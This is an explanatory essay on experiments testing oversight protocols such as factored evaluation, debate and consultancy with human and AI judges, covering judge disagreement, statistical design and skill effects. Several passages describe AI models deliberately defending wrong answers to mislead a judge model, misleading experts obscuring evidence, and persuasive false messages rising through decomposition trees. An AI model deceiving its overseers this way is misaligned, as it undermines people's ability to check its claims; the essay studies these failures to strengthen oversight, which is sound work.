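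Ought changed the judges' instructions slightly during the study in response to feedback from the judges, for instance by adding detail about what to do if they had seen other parts of a tree. Ought did not think the changes had affected the results. Comparing judgments from before and after each change would test this, provided the problems were equally difficult in both periods.

Contamination was harder to avoid because many participants judged more than one step of the same tree. A judge who has just seen weak quotations for a subclaim may find it hard to assume that the subclaim is true when rating the next step. Ought tried not to schedule anyone on the same tree twice, and never showed anyone both the one-level and the two-level version of a tree. It also asked participants whether they were contaminated and excluded their judgments if they said yes, but this works only if people notice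 that they are contaminated and admit it.

Pooling requires more people, which makes contamination more likely. With four judges for each step, an average two-level tree would need about 17 people to keep everyone isolated. With the 7.5 judges per step that Ought used, it would need 32, not counting the people needed for the other versions. Ought had to balance collecting more judgments against avoiding contamination and giving participants steady work, and it chose to collect more data when it could.

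Judging several steps of the same tree could make a person's later judgments more or less accurate. They might spot a contradiction between two steps, or carry a mistaken first impression through the whole tree. A team could measure the effect by comparing each person's first judgment on a tree, which earlier ones cannot have contaminated, with their later judgments on the same tree. The team would have to randomise the order of the steps, so that harder steps did not tend to come later.

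Ought proposed giving the judges better instructions and training, more practice with feedback, and help with figurative language. It also suggested using simpler steps in larger trees, or starting with an easier subject such as arithmetic. It tested none of these remedies. Ought had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool for forecasting. It therefore remains unknown whether its judges disagreed because they lacked practice.

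### What disagreement can mean

Training is only worth trying if disagreement comes from something training can change. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of problems with the quality of labelled data, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on it. Four of them could make Ought's judges disagree. A judge may not follow the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, the material may not contain enough information, or the answer may depend on personal beliefs. The fifth is having the wrong kind of worker, such as a chatbot in a study of people.

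Feedback or retraining may help a careless judge, but unclear instructions need rewriting. Harvey and colleagues note that widespread disagreement usually indicates a problem with the task, yet managers have responded to it by rejecting many people's work and refusing to pay them. Ought concluded that the task was at least partly to blame because it had not been clear enough to participants.

Some of Ought's steps did not include enough information for a judge to reach the right answer. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The critic meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and did not fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Ought estimated that in cases like this a reader of the quotation alone could reasonably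 give the claim a probability above 60%, while someone who had read the whole review would put it below 10%. Even ideal judges who saw only the quotations would therefore have agreed on the wrong answer.

Asking the same people again helps to separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary lapses. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, using texts that earlier workers had disagreed about. One of the four tasks was deciding whether one statement follows from another, which resembles judging a step of an argument. On this task, two workers agreed with each other 58.6% of the time, while workers agreed with their own earlier answers 72.6% of the time. Workers therefore disagreed with themselves about two thirds as often as they disagreed with each other. They may have seemed more consistent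 than they were because they remembered some of their earlier answers.

Graded ratings show a similar pattern. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's scores for ambiguous pictures correlated at 0.673 with other people's scores and at 0.788 with their own scores five months later.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that asking people the same question more than once would help show why their answers vary. If people stick to their own answers but differ from each other, the question should be a matter of opinion, and if they also contradict themselves, it should be ambiguous or difficult. But when two specialists sorted the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their categories did not match the pattern of answers, and they often disagreed with each other. Repeated judgments can measure how often people change their answers,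 but may not explain why they do.

Written reasons give more information than answers alone. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people decide whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and write a reason for each answer. The four wrote 1,933 reasons for 500 pairs of statements. At least a month later, the same people saw all the reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense.

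In one pair, the first statement was that a type of newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that it can cost as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction because the text mentioned cents and not dollars. They rejected this reason after rereading it, presumably because a minimum price does not rule out a higher one. Two of the other three people still thought the reason made sense.

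The four people upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, but 37.6% of the pairs had at least one answer that the people who gave it no longer supported. Removing the answers that people rejected themselves raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Removing those that most of their colleagues rejected gave 0.69, though the increase is partly automatic because this method discards minority views. Mistakes therefore explained a good deal of the disagreement, but much of it remained after people reviewed the answers. People had also read each other's reasons by then, and some may have changed their minds because of a colleague's argument.

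Judges can disagree in this way even when each is sure of their answer. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that people gave a single answer in 83% of responses on a similar task, and that much of the variation came from differences between people. The researchers had planned to check the quality of the work with 12 items that an earlier group had labelled unanimously, but even these produced mixed answers. A decomposition team that bases its hidden test questions on the agreement of a few people could therefore dismiss judges for a reasonable reading.

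Agreement can also be misleading. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that in about 13% of the same dataset, people gave the same answer but understood the text differently. Two of Ought's judges might both rate a step at 80%, one because the quotations support the subclaim and the other because it sounds like something a critic would write. A percentile rule counts both ratings equally, although only the first judge has done the task.

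Ought's judges explained every rating, so once all the ratings were in, Ought could have run a second round like Weber-Genzel and colleagues', with judges reviewing their own and each other's reasons. A judge who rejected their own reason a month later would probably have made a mistake the first time, which pooling or a closer reading might prevent. A judge who stood by a reason that the others rejected might have understood the question differently, and Ought would have had to decide which interpretation it wanted before it could train anyone.

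## Separating the effect of the protocol from the skill of the people

An imaginary team hires physicists to solve problems under a new protocol, and asks members of the public to solve the same problems alone. The physicists get 84% right and the public 50%, so the team announces that its protocol adds 34 points. Two more groups would have told a different story (all the figures are invented):

| | Alone | Under the protocol | Gain from the protocol |
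|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Novices | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

The protocol accounts for two to four of the 34 points, and hiring experts accounts for the other 30 to 32. The split depends on which change the team makes first. Giving novices the protocol adds two points, and replacing them with experts then adds 32. If the team starts by hiring experts, that adds 30 points, and the protocol then adds four.

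The same protocol would look harmful if we compared novices who use it with experts who work alone, because the novices score 28 points lower. Someone who hopes to replace scarce experts with novices needs to know this gap, but it doesn't show whether the protocol helps anyone.

A team can randomise who uses the protocol, though not who is an expert. It would test everyone alone, sort them into experts and novices, and then draw lots within each group to decide who uses the protocol. The test has to come first because people who have used the protocol may have learned from it. OpenAI had no such randomised comparison when it changed its judges in 2019.

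The table also shows an interaction, meaning that the protocol's effect depends on the skill of the person using it. The protocol lowers experts' error rate by four percentage points, from 20% to 16%, but novices' by only two, from 50% to 48%. Detecting an interaction requires a large sample. If each person gives one answer, a team needs about 1,450 experts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the experts' four-point gain. For the same chance of detecting the two-point difference between the experts' gain and the novices', it needs about 15,600 people in each of the four groups, so a small study that finds no interaction can rule out only a very large one.

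### A model of one answer

Scores also depend on practice, on the individual worker and on the item, meaning the particular question or node. A simple model of one answer includes them all:

y = μ + βP + γS + δPS + λ(n) + w + i + e

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. P is 1 if the worker uses the protocol and 0 otherwise, and S is 1 if the worker is an expert and 0 otherwise. In the table, μ is 0.50, the score of a novice working alone. The protocol's gain for novices, β, is 0.02, and the advantage of experts working alone, γ, is 0.30. The interaction, δ, is 0.02, which is how much more experts gain from the protocol than novices do. Adding all four gives 0.84, the experts' score under the protocol.

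The term λ(n) is the gain from having done n earlier nodes, w is how much better or worse a worker is than others with the same label, and i is how much easier or harder an item is than the rest. The term e is whatever remains, including lucky guesses. Analysts often apply such a model to the log-odds of a right answer, so that it can't predict a score above 100%.

Leaving a term out of the model doesn't remove its influence on the results. If the protocol group gets easier items, the protocol will seem better than it is. If everyone in that group has done 200 nodes and nobody in the solo group has done any, no analysis can separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of practice. To separate them, the team would have to include both beginners and practised people in each condition.

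Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, fitted a model of this type to 97 freelancers' judgments on questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The model predicted the log-odds of the probability that people gave to the right answer, which varied more between items (standard deviation 0.85) than between workers (0.29). Someone who would otherwise be at 50% would be at 57% if they were one standard deviation better than the average worker, and at 70% if the item were one standard deviation easier. But these workers had all passed a screening and had seen the same AI-written answers before they gave their final ratings, both of which would make them more alike. The model also had no term for practice.

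### Why workers count for more than judgments

Teams with few workers often collect many judgments from each, which can make a result look much more precise than it is. Suppose nine workers give 300 judgments each under one protocol. The standard deviation between workers is 0.10, so a typical good worker scores ten points above the average. The residual variance is 0.25, about the most that a right-or-wrong answer can have. The standard error of the group's average score is:

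√(0.10²/9 + 0.25/2,700) ≈ 0.035

This is 3.5 points. An analyst who treated the 2,700 judgments as if they came from 2,700 different people would leave out the first term and report about one point. Collecting more judgments from the same workers hardly helps:

| Workers | Judgments from each | Total judgments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 300 | 2,700 | 3.5 points |
| 9 | 3,000 | 27,000 | 3.3 points |
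| 27 | 100 | 2,700 | 2.2 points |
| 90 | 30 | 2,700 | 1.4 points |

Nine workers may all happen to be good, and asking them more questions only measures more exactly how good those nine are.

The figure of 0.10 is realistic. Recchia and colleagues had ten people answer 48 questions with web searches but no AI help, and their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points over 48 answers. After subtracting the variance due to luck, the standard deviation between the people themselves was probably about ten points, though ten people are too few for a firm estimate.

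If two separate groups of nine each used one protocol, the difference between them would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so a ten-point gap would barely be significant. Having the same nine people use both protocols, with 150 judgments under each, removes the effect of their general ability and leaves the variation in how much each person benefits. If that variation has a standard deviation of five points, the standard error drops to 2.5 points with half the people and half the judgments. The team would have to randomise the order of the protocols and use new problems the second time, and some habits from the first protocol might still carry over.

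Items need the same care. If a study uses only ten questions, and those ten happen to suit debate, adding judges won't reveal it.

### What the debate experiments compared

In the first experiments on debate with human judges, reported in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one turn of argument nor two helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Carro and colleagues describe these as short debates without full access to the information. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that judges did ten points better in debate than in consultancy.

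The better result in Michael and colleagues' study may not be due only to the university debaters they recruited, because the comparison had changed too. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped at all, while Michael and colleagues tested whether debate beats consultancy. Debate could beat consultancy and still be no better than having no arguments.

Michael and colleagues drew the judges for both protocols from one small group, so a difference in hiring can't easily explain the ten-point gap. Their misleading experts were evidently capable, since many of the judges' errors in consultancy came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. But the study had only 19 participants. If they differed as much as the workers in the nine-worker example, the average for either protocol would be uncertain by at least 2.3 points, however many debates they judged. The result also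 doesn't show how debate would go between people who had never trained for it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used language models as the experts. Human judges again benefited substantially from debate. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while a stronger consultant made judges more likely to agree with it and therefore less accurate. The gap between debate and consultancy can grow partly because consultancy gets worse, so a team that reports only the gap hides how much debate itself improved.

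Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues used a harder baseline called open consultancy, in which the AI system defends the answer it prefers. Their systems were right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew the answers were right most of the time, so a person could score 75% by always accepting the system's answer.

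### Two studies of people who could simply agree

In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, 192 crowd workers from Prolific answered four questions each. They learned the interface and some questioning strategies in a tutorial that took a median of 18 minutes, then spent about seven minutes on each question. Everyone first guessed alone and then questioned a language model. A random half also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which is close to a one-turn debate.

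People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but those who read the arguments did not improve significantly more. An exploratory analysis did find that the arguments helped when the model's original answer was wrong.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that skill explains the difference between the two groups, and four questions gave participants little practice. The researchers also tested numeracy and syllogistic reasoning. Numeracy correlated weakly with accuracy (0.25), but neither skill predicted the outcomes in the fuller analyses. Half of the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI system improved by imitating their questioning, but knowing this had no significant effect.

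A right answer was not always evidence of good judgment. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In another 40, participants found contradictions or pieced together useful information. The remaining 12 included slips, one person who already knew the answer, and one who broke the rules by asking an outside source.

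Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. The gain may therefore have come from people answering what they knew and leaving the rest to the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 40%, while the model scores 60%. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, they score 68%, which is higher than either score alone and requires no ability to spot a bad argument. The advantage would shrink as models learned the facts that the person already knows.

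For their second study, the same researchers wanted more committed people, so they chose 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done a small version of the task promptly and cooperatively. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes per question checking an AI-written answer on the web. A random half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI system.

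| Group | People | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 106 in the first two groups together | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer and research suggestions | | 73% | 6 points |
| Web search without AI help | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The suggestions did not help, possibly because specialists thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The spread of the scores is more informative than the averages. Of the ten unaided people, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have moved people's scores towards the AI's own score of 75%, so a team looking for talented judges might have missed them if it had shown everyone those answers.

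The unaided group was small and recruited outside the randomised comparison. With a standard deviation of 12 points, its average has a standard error of almost four points, so its true average could be several points better or worse than those of the other groups. Screening also did not guarantee who did the work, because the rules permitted substitutes, and at least one participant handed the task to someone else.

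Pay and instructions changed partway through. The first wave of 67 people earned $17.50 per question whether or not they were right. The second wave of 39 also earned $15 for each correct answer and didn't have to use the full 20 minutes. The research suggestions significantly lowered accuracy in the first wave, from 74% to 72%, but not in the second. The new pay may have made people more careful, the new instructions may have helped, or the second wave may have been too small to show the harm. Each person saw the 48 questions in random order, so the data could also show whether people improved as they went, but the main analyses don't address this.

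### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues had each judge read only one debate, so practice on earlier debates can't explain their result. They recruited about 690 native English speakers on Prolific. They dropped those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and dropped some others at random to balance the groups, which left 507.

The debate and consultancy groups are hard to compare because the 80 consultancy judges started ten points ahead of the 92 debate judges. The consultancy judges' score then fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, and they finished nine points behind. That final difference has a standard error of nearly eight points, so it could easily be chance.

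The judges' changes of mind are more informative. Of the 54 debate judges who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer (35%), while 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one (11%). In consultancy, 16 of the 39 who were wrong became right (41%), and 18 of the 41 who were right became wrong (44%). Consultancy changed people's minds about equally often whether they started out right or wrong, whereas debate mostly changed the minds of those who started out wrong. The debate group's lower starting score can't explain this pattern by itself.

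The size of the gain is less certain. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them with other people or with AI models. Their answers before any discussion provide two more estimates of the same effect:

| What happened after the debate | People | Right before the debate | Right after it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 points |
| Discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 11.0 points |
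| Discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 3.8 points |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 10.2 points |

The gain of 16 points is the largest of three estimates, and 10 points is a better guess at how much reading a debate helped people like these. All three groups used the same kind of debate and recruited from the same platform, so much of the variation between the estimates probably comes from who happened to take part.

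Debate and consultancy also differed in ways unrelated to the second expert. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. Carro and colleagues describe assigning people at random to subtopics, but appear to have run the protocols as separate surveys. Debate judges only had to read, while consultancy judges had to ask questions. A judge who asks poor questions could do badly in consultancy even if a better questioner would have done well with the same single expert.

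Prior knowledge mattered too. With debate, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among judges who began with a true general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and from 20% to 44% among those who began with a false one. The less informed judges gained more, the opposite of the pattern in the invented table of experts and novices, but they still did worse than chance. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and neither gain was significant on its own.

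### Whether the liar was as good as the honest expert

A debate tests the judge properly only if the misleading expert argues well. In an invented example, judges are right in 80% of debates between equally skilled experts. They are right 90% of the time if the honest expert is the better debater, but only 65% if the misleading one is. A team that always gives its best debater the honest role would report 90% and wrongly attribute the extra 10 points to its protocol.

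The usual remedy is to have everyone argue both sides equally often. This keeps the honest side from getting all the talented people, but some people may argue well only when they believe what they are saying. A team should therefore also compare how persuasive each debater is in each role, on questions of equal difficulty.

Using two copies of one AI model doesn't fully solve this either. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, both debaters were the same model, so neither had more knowledge or general ability. But an earlier paper with the same lead author is titled *AI debaters are more persuasive when arguing in alignment with their own beliefs*. The researchers also had to require a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position. If the model was better at defending the truth, these debates would have been easier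 to judge than debates in which the liar was equally skilled.

Most of the wrong answers in Recchia and colleagues' studies were the AI system's own mistakes, so the studies show more about how people handle a mistaken expert than about how they handle a deceptive one. The researchers warned that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs were consistent.

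A team can vary the deceiver's skill while keeping the judge the same. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, did this with AI models in both roles. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each of 198 difficult science questions and told it to defend a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told about this, accepted the wrong answer 12 times. When Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer 18 times. The increase could be due to chance (p = .307), and instructions may not produce the most skilled deceiver available. Still, the same design would work with human judges and would show how fast their accuracy falls as the deceiver improves.

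### A weak check and a careless checker

Even a perfectly careful worker will let some false claims through if the protocol gives them the wrong thing to check. Zhang and colleagues separate this fault from human error in a mathematical analysis. They use q for the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and c for the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most:

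1 − c(1 − q)

The formula makes the pessimistic assumption that every botched check lets the false claim through.

In one invented protocol, q is 0.20 and c is 0.90. In another, q is 0.10 and c is 0.80. Both have a false-claim rate of 28%, so an experimenter who looked only at that rate might find no difference between them. Perfect training would reduce the rate to 20% in the first protocol and 10% in the second. The second protocol has the better check, but its workers need more help.

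True claims can help tell the two cases apart. Suppose a claim has to pass four checks, and the expert always supplies what the worker needs. A true claim then passes whenever the worker makes no mistakes, so it passes at least 66% of the time under the first protocol and 41% under the second. The actual rates may be higher because a careless worker may also pass a true claim by luck. A team could estimate q more directly by having specialists or a computer program carry out the same checks without time pressure.

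In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has a conflict. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks one at random. If only one of 100 requirements fails, a perfect check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. With a c of 0.90, the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. Training the organiser would hardly help, because even a perfect check would rarely find the conflict.

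The analysis also predicts that the effect of decomposition depends on skill. Zhang and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when a check demands more attention, and that expertise reduces this effect. In one example, a person verifies a product of two matrices (tables of numbers) either by multiplying everything out or by doing five small random tests. Under their assumptions, a person who does the full calculation accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% target, while a person who does the five tests accepts one at most 3.3% of the time. If the full calculation demanded half as much attention, its maximum error rate would fall to 3.4%, which meets the target. Decomposition might therefore help beginners with work that experts can already check in one go.

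No people took part, and the numbers for attention and expertise are assumptions. Measuring c will be difficult because it isn't a fixed property of a person. A misleading expert can make the same worker less reliable by giving accurate answers in a confusing form, so an average success rate measured with cooperative experts would overestimate how reliable the worker is with a misleading one.

Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment with three groups of people. The first would review a whole claim at once, the second would do small checks with all the evidence in front of them, and the third would do small checks but request evidence as they went. The researchers would randomly divide people of similar expertise among the groups and give every group the same tools and total time. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of splitting the review into small checks, and comparing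 the last two would show whether requesting evidence helps. The researchers would also record each check to find out whether a failure came from missing evidence or from a person misjudging the evidence they had.

### What human failures show about AI

Even a perfect experiment on people would not show how far its results apply to AI systems. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects decomposition schemes to have the same problems as human organisations, mainly because the workers in these schemes are usually people or models that imitate people. Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of the schemes, objected that Wentworth had not shown why the experience of companies should apply to a tree of copies of one person.

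Dai pointed out that copies of one person would share the same interests, unlike employees. Economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient generally depend on conflicts of interest. Copies would have much less reason than employees to exaggerate their own contributions, for example. They would also provide almost unlimited labour, so a tree could devote far more of it to coordination than a company can.

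Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. It is hard to work out whose contribution helped, even when nobody is trying to take credit. He also doubted that extra coordinators would help much, since companies could already hire more of them and mostly don't.

Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They saved much of this time by letting people do as they liked and pay the house a fee based on the risk they took. Negotiating had been difficult because the housemates didn't know what each activity was worth to the others, and sharing goals had not solved this. Dai accepted that this happens, but answered that a tree with free labour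 might be able to do the detailed work of finding out.

Wentworth also described a failure that can happen without bad intentions. A worker deep in the tree ignores the question and instead makes a stirring argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the next worker is convinced, they pass the message up another level. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top, whether or not they were true. Human experiments with a few dozen nodes may be too small to reveal this problem, so a success with people could be misleading too.

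People and AI systems differ most clearly in training. Each new person might need hundreds of hours of practice to learn an elaborate protocol. If it takes 200 hours and a tree needs 1,000 isolated workers, training them would take 200,000 hours, whereas developers could teach one model and copy it 1,000 times. One of Wentworth's critics suggested that a tree of copies could devote 90% or even 99% of its work to incentives, checking and training, a share that would bankrupt most human projects. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do that work itself, and that designing good incentives and checks is about as hard as the original problem.

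Failures caused by lack of practice are weak evidence about a well-trained model. Relay's players averaged fewer than three turns each, while a model could have the equivalent of thousands. Practice matters less when the worker never had the necessary information. Some of Ought's film-review judges were in this position, and a perfectly trained model with the same quotations would also have failed unless it already knew the film. Using copies of one model would also remove some of the variety that lets one worker catch another's mistake.

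In Carro and colleagues' study, the same debate protocol affected human and AI judges differently. People improved after reading the debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models started with more knowledge than the human judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the ability to weigh an argument. Still, a developer who had seen only the human results might have expected debate to help Gemma too.

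A more direct test would mix people and models in one tree. The software would randomly assign each node to a trained person or a trained model, with the same text and limits for both. If models succeeded on the nodes where people failed, the human failures would be weak evidence about AI. If both failed on the same nodes, even after the people had practised until they stopped improving, the researchers should look for the fault in how the protocol divides the problem.
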